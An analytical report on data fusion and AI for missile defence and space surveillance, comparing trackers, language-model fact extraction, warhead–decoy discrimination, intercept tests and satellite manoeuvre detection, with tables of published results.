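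Liu and Dai (2026), in *Causal neural set filtering for online multi-target tracking*, compared learned and classical trackers. They simulated objects moving as points in a square 20 metres wide, starting with 6 to 10 and never exceeding 16. In the easiest setting, the sensor detected each object 95% of the time, its readings had no position error, and there were about 5 false readings per frame. In the hardest, detection fell to 85%, the readings were noisy, and there were about 15 false readings per frame. Each tracker ran on 50 sequences per setting. The score, where lower is better, adds position errors to a penalty for each object missed or falsely reported, equal to a one-metre error.

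| Tracker | Type | Error, easiest setting | Error, hardest setting | Mean error, all three settings | Time per frame (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-hypothesis tracking | Classical | 0.58 | 2.58 | 1.59 | 89 |
| δ-GLMB | Classical | 0.25 | 2.03 | 1.09 | 1,615 |
| PMBM | Classical | 0.27 | 1.95 | 1.07 | 81 |
| Track-MT3 | Learned | 0.61 | 1.68 | 1.09 | 117 |
| CNSF (the new method) | Learned, with Kalman-type updates | 0.17 | 1.65 | 0.88 | 31 |

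The new tracker had a 17% lower mean error than PMBM, the best classical method, and ran more than twice as fast. Track-MT3, an older learned tracker, did well in the hardest setting but was the worst in the easiest.

Liu and Dai gave the classical methods an advantage by supplying the simulator's true detection rates and noise levels. But they allowed multiple-hypothesis tracking only 8 hypotheses, far fewer than Motro and Ghosh had shown to be practical, so its poor result is weak evidence of what the method can do. The learned trackers also had an advantage because they trained on data from the same simulator that produced the test, whereas a new missile may move in ways that no training data contain.

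Liu and Dai also removed parts of their tracker to find out which ones mattered. Performance fell most when they dropped the rule that each reading can belong to only one object. The mean error rose from 0.88 to 1.52, and in the hardest setting the penalty for invented objects rose more than fivefold. The rule comes from classical tracking, so the result favours combining the two approaches over replacing one with the other. *Attention-Bayesian Hybrid Approach to Modular Multiple Particle Tracking* (2025) also combines them, on the grounds that transformers cope well with large sets of hypotheses but can do worse with small ones and are often hard to interpret. It uses transformers only to narrow down the matches and leaves the tracking to a Kalman filter. That division would also suit DIU, which wants transparent reasoning, because an analyst can check a Kalman update by hand.

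### Turning reports into facts

Before a tracker can use a sentence such as "the brigade moved two jammers to the northern coast last week", software has to extract the event (a move), the actor (the brigade), the equipment (two jammers), the place and the date. It can then store them in a knowledge graph, linking the jammers to the brigade and the brigade to its country. If a satellite loses its signal over that coast, a query can follow the links from the coast to the jammers and on to the country that may be responsible.

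*Enabling Transparent Cyber Threat Intelligence Combining Large Language Models and Domain Ontologies* (2025) shows how a language model can do this for reports on computer attacks. The developers give the model examples of earlier graphs and an ontology, which is a fixed list of the kinds of things and links that the graph may contain. The model must return its answer in a set format that other software can check. This check catches forbidden kinds of links, but it can't detect when a permitted link is false.

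False and missing links are still common. *CMNIE* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 13,000 short passages of Chinese military news, in which people marked events and their details, named things, and the relations between them. The F1 scores below, out of 100, combine the share of extracted facts that are correct with the share of marked facts that the model found. The last column shows how well pairs of human annotators agreed on a sample of 500 passages before experts settled their differences.

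| Task | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Small model trained for the task | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 39.4 | 49.4 | 70.3 | 87.4 |
| Details of events | 31.8 | 34.4 | 47.9 | 74.6 |
| Named things | 46.5 | 46.7 | 71.0 | 86.9 |
| Relations | 24.2 | 19.2 | 50.2 | 72.7 |

The general models worked from instructions alone, and both date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better. The scoring was also strict. When Yu and colleagues accepted answers with up to two extra words or word parts, DeepSeek's score for events rose from 49.4 to 71.3, so many of its errors were about where a phrase begins or ends. Such errors may be harmless, but they can also cut off a missile's model number.

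Both general models scored lowest on relations, which matter most for a knowledge graph. A relation counts as correct only if the model also correctly identifies both of the things it connects, so errors add up. The small model, with 7 billion parameters, did much better because it had trained on 8,000 labeled passages. To get the same gain on intelligence reports, a bidder would need thousands of examples labeled by people with security clearances.

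### Why reports and radar readings are hard to combine

Even a fact correctly extracted from a report lacks most of what a Kalman filter needs. A radar reading has a time, a position and a known error, but a report may give the place as "near the northern base" and the time as "recently", and nobody has measured how often its author is right. It may also be unclear which event the report describes. Schubert's *Managing Inconsistent Intelligence* therefore sorts reports into groups by event before fusing them, and uses a fast classifier to assign each new report to a group.

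One approach is to treat people's free-text observations as another sensor with its own error. *Language-Aided State Estimation* (2025) does this with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about the true situation and gives more weight to those that fit the latest evidence. This filter was more accurate than a rival filter and lost less accuracy when the wording was unfamiliar.

In *Language as a Sensor*, Naveen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when software misjudges how much error a sentence may contain. A robot hears "I left my backpack on the table" and must combine the remark with its camera data. It may not know which table the speaker means, or where on the table the backpack is. An intelligence report that places a launcher "at the base" can leave the same uncertainty about which base is meant and where on it the launcher is.

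The researchers asked general-purpose AI models for an object's location and a margin of error. One model's real errors were typically about five times as large as the ones it stated, even though the researchers had told it which piece of furniture the speaker meant. They then combined the estimates with camera data in 44 simulated runs in which the camera observed the object at some point. With the camera alone, the system gave the true location about half the probability that a blind guess would have given it. Adding the general-purpose models' estimates lowered this to between a sixth and a five-hundredth of the blind guess's probability. Estimates from a model trained to state realistic errors raised it to more than 40 times the blind guess's probability.

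Naveen and colleagues conclude that a robot with overconfident language estimates would do better to ignore language, but their results support a narrower claim. Only the worst of the three general-model systems scored below the camera alone by clearly more than the margin of error. In ten other runs, where the camera never observed the object, all three scored higher than the camera alone, though one only slightly. An overconfident report probably does the most harm when it overrides good sensor data, and even a poor report may help when there are no such data.

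### Counting one source twice

Naveen and colleagues also assume that each remark is a separate piece of evidence, but intelligence reports often share a source. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a missile test this week at 10%. An informant then says a test is coming, and such a report is four times as likely if that is true as if it is false. The chance rises to 31%. If two agencies send similar reports and the analyst treats them as independent, the chance rises to 64%, and a third report raises it to 88%. But if all three agencies spoke to the same informant, it should have stayed at 31%.

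Language models could make it harder to notice that two accounts come from the same source. Two summaries they write of one report may not share a single phrase, so a search for copied text would miss the connection. An adversary could exploit this by planting one false story where several agencies will find it. *Validation of Information Fusion* (2016) warns that an enemy who hides real information and exposes false information can steer fusion software towards a wrong conclusion that the enemy can partly predict.

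Sensor networks can count the same reading twice, a problem engineers call data incest. The Kalman update assumes that the errors of its inputs are independent. Two independent readings with errors of 10 km each give a fused error of 7.1 km. If one reading arrives twice by different routes, the software will also calculate 7.1 km, although the true error is still 10 km. According to *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023), once the calculated error is too small, the software gives too little weight to new readings that could correct the estimate.

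The Stone Soup tutorial demonstrates the effect with two simulated sensors. One sensor sends its data both directly to the final fusion point and to an intermediate one, which then sends its fused tracks to the final point. The final tracks have a smaller stated error than those from a network without the extra route, even though both networks use the same measurements, so judging by stated error alone would favor the worse network.

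The software can make an exact correction by combining the two estimates and then removing the information they share. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) explains that, to do this, the software has to know the history of every item that any part of the network has sent or received. The provenance records in DIU's solicitation, which help an analyst check an alert, could also let the software recognise a reading or report that it has already counted.

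If the history is missing, engineers can use a more cautious rule called covariance intersection, which Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues, in *Decentralized Data Fusion*, give as a safeguard. For a single number, it is:

1/P_f = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x_f/P_f = ω x₁/P₁ + (1 − ω) x₂/P₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two estimates, P₁ and P₂ are their variances, and x_f and P_f are the fused estimate and its variance. The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the software usually picks the value that minimizes P_f. If the same reading arrives twice with an error of 10 km, the fused error correctly stays at 10 km. But it also stays at 10 km if the two readings are independent, so the rule misses the accuracy that combining them could have gained. In the earlier example of 100 and 106 km, it keeps only the better sensor's reading, with an error of 2 km instead of 1.96.

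Secrecy makes the exact correction harder. If two agencies hide the names of their informants from each other, neither can tell whether both are relying on the same person. A system with access to both names could check, but the agencies would have to trust it with them. *Fusing restricted information* (2017) describes a more drastic outcome, in which information is left out of the shared picture entirely to keep its source safe.

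## Why is it hard to tell a warhead from the objects around it?

Closely spaced objects, the first problem DIU listed, are particularly difficult in missile defence, where software has to work out how many objects are travelling together and which one is the warhead. Researchers have recently made large gains in counting the objects, at least in simulation. Finding the warhead is harder because the attacker can choose what the other objects look like.

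### The resolution limit

Light spreads as it passes through a telescope's opening, so even a perfect telescope turns a distant point into a small blurred disc. The discs of two objects merge when the angle between them is smaller than about

θ ≈ 1.22 λ / D

Here θ is the angle in radians, λ is the wavelength and D is the aperture, the width of the opening. For an infrared sensor that works at 10 micrometres with a 0.5 m aperture, θ is 0.0000244 radians. At 3,000 km this is 73 m, so two objects closer together than that (measured across the line of sight) blur into one. From 1,000 km away, the same sensor could separate objects 24 m apart, but from geosynchronous orbit they would have to be nearly 900 m apart.

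A warhead is only about a metre long, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of ten scientists and engineers. To show its shape from 3,000 km at this wavelength, a telescope would need a mirror about 37 m wide, more than five times as wide as the James Webb Space Telescope's.

Radars, by contrast, measure distance much more finely than direction. For a radar with 3 cm waves and an antenna 12 m wide, the same formula gives a blur of about 9 km at 3,000 km. But the radar can tell two objects apart if their distances from it differ by at least c / 2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the range of frequencies in the pulse. If B is 1 gigahertz, that is 15 cm.

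Blurring is worst soon after the missile releases its objects. If two of them drift apart at 1 metre per second, they are 73 m apart after 73 seconds and more than a kilometre apart after 20 minutes. At 5 cm per second, they would take 24 minutes, most of the midcourse phase, to drift 73 m apart.

### Separating objects inside one blur

When two objects merge into one blur, the blur is slightly wider than a single object's. For example, if two equally bright objects are 3,000 km away and 38 m apart, which is about half the resolution limit, their blur is about 12% wider than normal in one direction. Software with a precise measurement of the telescope's normal blur can use this difference to work out what the wider blur contains.

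Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DISTA-Net++*, describe the usual method. It divides each pixel into smaller cells and treats every cell as a possible position for an object. It then looks for the brightness values, s, that minimise

‖z − Gs‖² + μ‖s‖₁

Here z is the recorded image and G holds the blur that an object in each cell would produce. The first term measures how badly the proposed objects reproduce the image. The second adds up their brightness, weighted by μ. Together they favour explanations with few objects. A classical algorithm called ISTA alternates between improving the fit and setting the faintest cells to zero.

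An image of 11 by 11 pixels provides 121 numbers, but dividing each pixel into nine cells gives 1,089 unknown brightness values, so many different answers can fit the same image. For example, one bright object can produce almost the same image as two dimmer ones.

*DISTA-Net* (2025), the first deep-learning attempt at the task, turns the steps of ISTA into layers of a neural network and adapts their settings to each image. DISTA-Net++ extends this by first estimating the number of objects and keeping exactly that many, and by letting positions fall anywhere within a cell instead of only at the centre.

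Xu and colleagues trained it on 80,000 simulated images and tested it on another 10,000, each containing one to five objects as little as 0.52 of the resolution limit apart. Of the 22 other methods they compared it with, DISTA-Net counted the objects most accurately. The detection score below, out of 100, measures how well the software finds objects to within 0.05 to 0.25 pixels of their true positions. The position error covers only objects that the software found.

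| Method | Images with the right count | Detection score | Position error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISTA (classical) | 11.7% | 6.3 | 0.146 |
| DISTA-Net | 48.9% | 46.6 | 0.132 |
| DISTA-Net with the counting step | 87.8% | 43.8 | 0.132 |
| DISTA-Net with free positions | 59.3% | 88.9 | 0.047 |
| DISTA-Net++ (both additions) | 97.1% | 87.5 | 0.046 |

If the sensor in the earlier example had pixels of the same relative size, each would cover about 77 m at 3,000 km. The position error would fall from about 10 m to 3.5 m.

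These are impressive results on a highly simplified problem. The main test images contained no noise. The brightest object in the data was only 14% brighter than the faintest, but a spent rocket stage and a small fragment could differ far more. The software also discards any second object within 0.4 pixels of one it has accepted. This did no harm in the test, because the simulated objects were always at least about half a pixel apart, but real objects could be closer together.

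Performance also fell in crowded scenes. After training on images with up to ten objects, DISTA-Net++ counted the objects correctly in about 60% of images with nine. Xu and colleagues also added sensor noise, but reported only how much their network outperformed DISTA-Net, so its absolute accuracy under noise is unclear.

Nobody can look at a real blur and mark the true positions of objects inside it, which is the argument for treating simulation as the only sound source of training data. That conclusion seems slightly too strong, because a closer or sharper sensor could record the true positions for some real images, though somebody would have to arrange the observations.

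Noise matters because it sets a limit that no algorithm can beat. *Mathematical Theory of Computational Resolution Limit in Multi-dimensions* gives a formula for the smallest spacing at which software can count n objects along a line. That 2021 paper finds that the spacing is proportional to

(σ / m)^(1/(2n − 2))

where σ is the noise level and m is the brightness of the faintest object. To halve the spacing, a sensor needs a signal 4 times as strong relative to the noise for two objects, 16 times for three and 256 times for five. *A mathematical theory of super-resolution and two-point resolution* (2022) shows that two objects become countable below the classical limit once the signal is more than four times the noise. Radar has similar limits, which depend on the signal strength and the number of reflecting points, according to *Performance Boundaries and Tradeoffs in Super-Resolution Imaging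 Technologies for Space Targets* (2024).

Without noise, σ is zero and the formula sets no minimum spacing. Success on noise-free images is therefore weak evidence that a method will work with real sensors, especially in the "degraded data environments" where DIU wants high-confidence notifications.

Speed looks like a smaller obstacle. DISTA-Net++ needs about 35 billion operations for each patch of 11 by 11 pixels, which is a heavy load for a satellite's processor. But in *Beyond Unfolding*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the repeated rounds with a single pass, and they report similar accuracy to earlier networks at 60 times the speed.

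### Light and heavy objects on one path

Defenders who count every object correctly must still work out which one is the warhead. A missile also releases its spent final stage, pieces of insulation and other debris, and perhaps decoys. Gravity accelerates them all equally, and in space there is no air to slow the light ones, so a balloon and a warhead that leave the missile at the same velocity will follow the same path for 20 minutes or more. Even if the attacker uses no decoys, defenders have to sort warheads from tanks and booster stages, according to a JASON summary quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). JASON is a group of scientists who advise the government.

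Telling the objects apart relies on other differences, such as temperature. A warhead is heavy and stores a lot of heat, so it cools slowly in the Earth's shadow. A thin shell of the same size and surface that stored a hundredth as much heat per degree would initially cool about a hundred times as fast. *An Overview of Sensors for Long Range Missile Defense* (2022) concludes that infrared readings can distinguish a balloon from a warhead when path and shape cannot, but adds that an attacker can alter a balloon's infrared signature.

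Motion is another cue. A warhead usually spins to stay stable, and its axis slowly wobbles like a top's. If the wobble moves the warhead's tip around a circle 10 cm in radius once a second, the tip travels at 0.63 metres per second. A radar with 3 cm waves would register this as a change of up to 42 hertz in the echo's frequency, on top of the much larger shift from the warhead's flight. *Classification of Space Objects by Using Deep Learning with Micro-Doppler Signature Images* (2021) uses a neural network to recognise such patterns. The paper assumes that decoys and debris tumble, which would make them easy to tell from a steadily spinning warhead.

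But *A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase* (2022) assumes that decoys wobble in the same way as warheads, and that only debris tumbles. Both studies could report good results, but a defender needs to know whether an enemy's decoys tumble, because a classifier that relies on tumbling would fail against decoys that don't.

Infrared sensors can also pick up rotation. From 100 km away, even a fairly large object fills only one pixel, but its brightness changes as it turns. *Estimating Shape and Micro-Motion Parameter of Rotationally Symmetric Space Objects from the Infrared Signature* (2016) uses these changes to estimate an object's shape and motion. Radar can measure length more directly. A radar with a range resolution of 15 cm divides a metre-long warhead pointing at it into about seven segments, and the strength of the echo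 from each segment gives a rough profile.

The most reliable cue comes when the objects re-enter the atmosphere, where drag slows the light ones much more than the heavy ones. An object with the warhead's shape but 1% of its mass slows 100 times as quickly at the same speed and height. According to the American Physical Society, the atmosphere strips away lightweight decoys only in about the last 10 seconds before the warhead explodes. A warhead travelling at 7 km per second is by then within about 70 km of its target. Only an interceptor based nearby could still reach it, so this cue can help to protect a city or a base but not a whole country.

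Published studies describe several ways to weaken these cues. An attacker can make decoys resemble the warhead, make the warhead resemble the decoys, or give every object a different appearance so that none stands out. An attacker can also damage or interfere with sensors. Disguising the warhead is especially difficult for the defender because software trained to recognize ordinary warheads may reject the disguised one.

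### What the physicists' panel found

The American Physical Society panel asked whether the United States could stop one North Korean intercontinental missile, or ten fired in quick succession. It left out the larger Russian and Chinese forces. Its members came from universities, the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories and arms-control groups. They concluded that American defences had low capability and probably still would in 15 years, and that telling a warhead from the objects around it was one of the main unsolved problems.

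They looked most closely at Ground-based Midcourse Defense, whose interceptors destroy a warhead by colliding with it in space. The system has 44 interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California. Operators would fire four or five at each object that might be the warhead, so they could engage about nine to eleven objects in total. Ten missiles, each carrying one warhead and one convincing decoy, would present twenty such objects.

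Firing several interceptors helps only if they aim at the right object. If each had a 55% chance of hitting its target and the failures were independent, four would have a 96% chance of at least one hit. But if the warhead and a single decoy seem equally likely to be the real one, and all four interceptors go after the same object, the chance of hitting the warhead drops to 48%.

The panel found weaknesses throughout the sensor network. The floating X-band radar uses short waves that show fine detail, but its view is too narrow to cover several missiles at once, and it must already be in the right place. The newer Long-Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska can follow several missiles, but its longer waves give less detail. An interceptor's infrared sensor first detects the objects about a minute before impact and can't resolve them until the last few seconds.

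The panel also found that the system had limited ability to combine the interceptor's infrared data with radar data. Better data fusion could therefore use information that the sensors already collect.

The Missile Defense Agency disagreed with the first edition of the panel's study. According to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022), the agency pointed to a positive report from the Pentagon's tester, praise from senior officers and recent test successes. To tell warheads from other objects, the agency has focused on better sensors, including the Alaska radar. It also pursued a plan to track and identify objects with lasers mounted on drones, but the Pentagon requested no money for this in 2022.

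The American Physical Society quotes the Pentagon's test office as finding in 2024 that the system, with all its planned sensors, had shown it could defend against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The panel accepted that the system might provide some capability in such cases. The remaining dispute is whether an attacker would keep the countermeasures simple.

### What the intercept tests show

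The panel counted hits in 11 of 20 tests of the ground-based system's interceptors between 1999 and early 2025. Even if all 20 had tested the same equipment under the same conditions, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 34% to 74%. The agency changed the interceptors during that period, so the total is even less useful for estimating the current ones' success rate.

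The hits prove that an interceptor can find and strike a target in space at enormous speed, but they provide much less evidence that it can tell a warhead from other objects. When the agency included decoys, it made them much brighter or much dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor in advance to use that difference. All the successful tests took place when the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. Only two of the 20 tests used targets with intercontinental range, and only one involved firing two interceptors together. As of 2021, no flight test of the system had included complex countermeasures.

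There are practical reasons to keep the tests easy. Each one costs $200 million to $300 million, the agency wants successes partly to convince other countries that their missiles would fail, and it is reasonable for developers to start with easy tests. But after more than two decades, there is still no public demonstration that the interceptors can pick a warhead out from realistic decoys. *The "Golden Dome"*, the abstract of a 2026 talk to the American Physical Society, makes the same criticism about realistic threats in general.

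### Could AI solve the problem?

AI could help by combining cues that are weak on their own. Suppose a warhead travels with 20 decoys, and a temperature reading is five times as likely to come from a warhead as from a decoy. That reading raises an object's chance of being the warhead from about 5% to 20%. If its wobble and radar profile are each also five times as likely to come from a warhead, the chance rises to 86%. A person could do this calculation for one object, but software can repeat it for hundreds as new readings arrive, and may find useful combinations that nobody thought to look for.

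The sum assumes that the three cues are independent. If a decoy imitates all three, the extra cues add little. If a decoy and a warhead produce the same readings in every sensor, no software can tell them apart. Software also cannot recover detail that the sensors never recorded.

An imperfect classifier would still be useful. Suppose it correctly flags 95% of warheads and wrongly flags 5% of decoys. If an attack had one warhead and 20 decoys, it would flag about two objects on average. Firing four interceptors at each flagged object would take about 8 interceptors, instead of the 84 needed to fire at all 21 objects. But with ten warheads and 200 decoys, it would flag about 20 objects, which would take 80 interceptors. If its errors were independent, there would also be a 40% chance that it missed at least one warhead, which would be disastrous if the warheads were nuclear.

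Developers also have few real examples to train on, so it is unclear how they could reach even 95%. North Korea claimed to have tested three warheads and a decoy in June 2024, but the American Physical Society judges from South Korean video that the test probably failed. Other countries' missile tests supply real data on their missiles, but those countries can test some countermeasures adequately on the ground, where foreign sensors would not record them. Data from American intercept tests could mislead a classifier. If it were trained on tests in which the decoys were always much brighter or dimmer than the target, it might rely on brightness and fail when an enemy's decoys were as bright as the warhead.

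### More sensors, more time and simulated threats

Supporters of AI can reply that the sensors could be changed. When one object is behind another, a satellite may see them as one, but a second satellite viewing from the side may separate them easily. Telescopes can also separate some pairs of objects that radars cannot, and vice versa. Critics of the current system have also called for combining sensors. In 2012 the National Academies recommended having X-band radars and infrared sensors watch the same objects for long periods, with software fusing the results.

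In February 2026, under the title "Sensors and Seekers for Fire Control", DIU requested low-cost sensors that could become part of such a network. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they should distinguish decoys from real missile threats and fit on either satellites or ground-based interceptors. The satellite versions should last five years in orbit. DIU wants companies to be able to make more than 100 a year.

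Perez writes in MeriTalk that the sensors may use infrared, radio waves, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) or a combination. Lidar could help with the resolution limit, because a sensor working at a wavelength of 1 micrometre has a tenth of the blur of one working at 10 micrometres with the same aperture. It would still need enough reflected light to detect the object. DIU wants laboratory demonstrations within six to nine months.

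Cheaper sensors would also make it easier to watch the objects from nearby. In 2013 the Pentagon cancelled an earlier satellite project, the Precision Tracking Space System. The National Academies had criticised it as very expensive and said its satellites would be too far from the objects to provide useful data for telling warheads from other objects.

Watching for longer also helps, because software can average N images to reduce random noise by a factor of √N. Under the formula for counting objects, halving the smallest countable spacing takes 16 images for two objects and 256 for three. A sensor taking ten images a second would collect the 16 in less than two seconds and the 256 in about 26 seconds. Five objects would require more than 65,000 images, which would take 1.8 hours, far longer than the missile's flight. Averaging alone therefore can't separate a tight cluster. Software can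 do better by also tracking how the objects move relative to one another. *SeqCSIST* (2025) extends the separation of close infrared objects from single images to sequences.

If interceptors in orbit attack early in midcourse, however, the sensors have less time to study the objects that the missile released, according to *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026). The defender would have to choose between acting early on poor evidence and waiting for better evidence with less time left to act.

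Synthetic data could supply the missing examples if engineers vary the shape, temperature and motion of the simulated warheads and decoys. *Space Target Classification Improvement by Generating Micro-Doppler Signatures Considering Incident Angle* (2022) generates radar signatures for different viewing angles, because the same wobble produces a different echo when viewed from the side. A classifier trained on many variations is less likely to depend on one accidental feature.

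But developers still need real data to find out where the simulation is wrong. *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024) covers an easier case, radar images of ten types of military ground vehicle. The researchers simulated the images from computer models they found online, and accepted that the models might differ from the real vehicles, for instance in the position of moving parts. They could compare the results with real radar images, which is impossible for an enemy decoy that nobody has observed.

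In 2021, the Pentagon's test office found that the department's missile-defence simulations lagged behind realistic threats in how they modelled countermeasures, debris and the number of attacking missiles. It also found that the simulations could not support numerical estimates of the defences' effectiveness.

A separate team could make simulated tests harder by designing the threats and keeping them secret from the software's developers. In 2010, JASON recommended independent "Red Team" challenges for the missile defence programme. If DIU did the same with its bidders, it could at least measure how much their software's accuracy falls when a decoy behaves in a way not included in the training data.

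## How can software recognise a threatening satellite?

A missile crew has about half an hour to judge an object that has just appeared. An analyst who watches satellites usually knows the object already, because it may have been in orbit for years, and evidence about it builds up over hours, weeks or months. The analyst also has to work out what the satellite is for, because two satellites can follow the same path towards another satellite, one to repair it and the other to disable it.

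### From a missed prediction to possible explanations

The software can do the job in five steps:

1. It predicts where the satellite will be if nobody fires its engine.
2. It compares the prediction with new readings. A gap too large for measurement error or air drag suggests a manoeuvre.
3. It compares the manoeuvre with the satellite's own past and with the behaviour of similar satellites.
4. It calculates how close the new orbit will bring the satellite to others, and when.
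5. It lists the possible explanations and ranks them by how well they fit the evidence.

The second step relies on a simple rule. If a satellite in a circular orbit speeds up by Δv, then after a time t it lags behind its predicted position by about

L = 3 Δv t

Suppose a radar finds satellite A 52 km behind its predicted position, two days after the last sighting. If prediction errors of about 4 km are normal after two days, the gap is 13 times the normal error. A solar storm would not explain it, because the added drag would lower A's orbit and move it ahead of its predicted position. So A has probably fired its engine. Either a burn of 0.1 metres per second just after the last sighting or one of 0.2 metres per second a day later would explain the gap. Another sighting would show which burn occurred, since the larger one makes A drift twice as fast.

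Say it was the smaller burn. A is now about 180 m higher on average and falling back by 26 km a day towards satellite B, which belongs to another country and was 150 km behind when A fired. There are at least three explanations:

- **Station-keeping.** A's owner raised the orbit to make up for drag. If drag lowers A by 20 m a day, A will fall back by about 120 km over nine days and then start to pull ahead again. It will never come closer to B than 30 km.
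- **Inspection.** A will fire again to stop near B and photograph it.
- **Repair.** A will also stop near B, but B's owner has asked for the visit.

The starting probabilities in this table are invented. The last column assumes that stopping 5 km from B is 1,000 times as likely during an inspection or a repair as during station-keeping.

| Explanation | Before the burn | After the burn | After A stops 5 km from B |
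|---|---|---|---|
| Station-keeping | 95% | 95% | 2% |
| Inspection | 3% | 3% | 59% |
| Repair | 2% | 2% | 39% |

The first burn fits all three explanations equally well, so their probabilities don't change. The second almost rules out station-keeping, but inspection is still only one and a half times as likely as repair, a ratio that comes entirely from the starting assumption. To tell inspection from repair, an analyst needs evidence other than orbital data, such as a service contract or a photograph of a robotic arm. Even "inspection" could mean anything from taking pictures to preparing an attack.

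More observations would at least narrow down the orbit. In 2024 the Space Force was testing a tool called Machina for this, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA harnesses AI to keep tabs on space weapons, spy satellites*. An operator types in a problem, and the tool proposes which space-based sensors to use.

### The approach to ICEYE-X36

A real case in 2026 followed a similar course. In April, Russia launched six military satellites on one rocket. Asia Times reported that between 14 and 20 May, Russia changed the inclination of five of them (the tilt of their orbits to the equator) from 97 degrees to 97.8. This put them in the same orbital plane as ICEYE-X36, a commercial radar satellite whose Finnish-American operator supplies images to Ukraine's armed forces. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, dated July 2026, gives the number of satellites as four, not five.

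To tilt an orbit by an angle Δi, a satellite moving at speed v has to change its velocity by

Δv = 2v sin(Δi / 2)

At 7.6 km per second, a turn of 0.8 degrees requires a velocity change of about 106 metres per second, roughly a thousand times the burn in the example above, which station-keeping does not explain. The last part of an approach needs a much smaller burn. Once two satellites share an orbit, one that is 100 km ahead can drop back to the other in a day with a burn of about 0.4 metres per second. The large manoeuvre in May was therefore a clearer and much earlier warning than anything in the final days could be.

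On 12 October, commercial trackers that supply the US military's Joint Commercial Operations cell flagged a possible rendezvous. One of the Russian satellites, Cosmos 2612, had just moved into ICEYE-X36's orbit, about 555 km up, according to Livingstone (2026), in *‘The West can’t stop me’*. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) had planned to demonstrate its earlier tracking software with the same cell. In 2022, Tibco and ExoAnalytic were building the prototypes, which were meant to combine and display data from commercial and government sensors. DIU's *Commercial Space Industry Providing Tools To Advance and Augment Space Domain Awareness* (2022) lists complaints that the government's older tools took up too much of operators' time and were hard to share with allies. The Synthesis Engine solicitation is for software that also predicts what a threat will do.

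Cosmos 2612 made its closest approach on 18 October. Meduza's *Russia is escalating its confrontation with the West in orbit* (2026) cites the astronomer Marco Langbroek, who estimated the distance at 26 to 470 m and said that measurement errors prevented a more precise estimate. That is a wide range for an owner deciding whether to use fuel to move away. Livingstone quotes a post by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, who said it was probably the first rendezvous in low orbit between two working satellites without the consent of both owners.

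Specialists offered several motives:

- In RUSI's *Checkmate?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank written after the May manoeuvres, the likeliest aim is to intercept or jam the satellite's data. Intimidation comes second, because the manoeuvre used so much fuel, and destruction seems unlikely.
- Three days before the closest approach, Li (2026), in *Could Russia Be Poised to Use an On-Orbit Weapon*, warned that Russia might be betting on a weak Western response to an attack.
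- A US under-secretary of state called the behaviour "consistent with on-orbit weapons operations", Livingstone reported.
- General Douglas Schiess, the head of the Space Force, described it in November as a way of telling others that Russia has a capability, according to Harper (2026), in *Space Force chief*.

The attack Li feared did not come, but that does not show which of the other explanations was right. A rehearsal, an eavesdropping mission and a show of force could all have ended without an attack.

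### Learning what is normal

Software needs a record of a satellite's ordinary behaviour, which specialists call its pattern of life, to recognise odd behaviour. A satellite in geosynchronous orbit, for example, may make small corrections at regular intervals for months and then drift to a new position.

In 2024, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a competition in which teams had to find the moments when such patterns change. *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (2025) describes a dataset of 2,402 trajectories, each with a reading every two hours for six months. Of 126 registered teams, 35 submitted solutions. The regular readings make the task easier than real surveillance, which has long gaps between sightings.

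Software can also check a satellite that flies in a large group by comparing it with its neighbours. *Starlink Constellation* (2026) compares each Starlink satellite with the rest of its shell, the group that shares its height and tilt, from one day to the next. The largest shell had up to 2,140 satellites. One of them registered as moving on 80 days in a row because it was making a slow, deliberate descent, which made it drift ahead of the others. A detector that flags every departure from the group would have raised 80 alerts about this one harmless descent.

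Some changes in a satellite's behaviour are malfunctions. In November 2024, radars belonging to the company LeoLabs picked up irregular Doppler readings from Cosmos 2553, a suspected Russian weapon prototype. The readings indicated that it had begun to tumble, which suggests that it no longer worked, according to Payload's *Tumbling Russian Sat Highlights Counterspace Threat*. The unusual behaviour therefore probably meant that the satellite had become less dangerous.

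### Detecting one satellite's approach to another

Most manoeuvre detectors examine one satellite at a time. Kwon and Yoon (2026) argue in *PairWatch* that this overlooks what defines an approach, the motion of two satellites relative to each other. The target often does not manoeuvre, so its own orbit shows no sign of the approach.

One dataset contains 359 two-week records of satellite pairs, mostly from the public US catalogue. The records include 11 real close approaches by Russian inspector satellites between 2017 and 2020, 100 simulated approaches, and many harmless pairs that fly close together. One harmless pair is TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X, German radar satellites that map the ground together and pass within about 120 m of each other.

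PairWatch is a neural network that receives three measurements for each hour: how fast the distance between two satellites is changing, their relative speed, and the angle between their orbital planes. Kwon and Yoon withheld the distance itself because an attacker can wait far away and many harmless pairs fly close together. The network looks for an approach followed by a matching retreat.

Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen real approach as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless pair. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

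| Detector | All harmless pairs | Without the German pair | German pair only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM (hand-chosen measurements) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| LSTM-AD (neural network) | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| TranAD (neural network) | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| PairWatch | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

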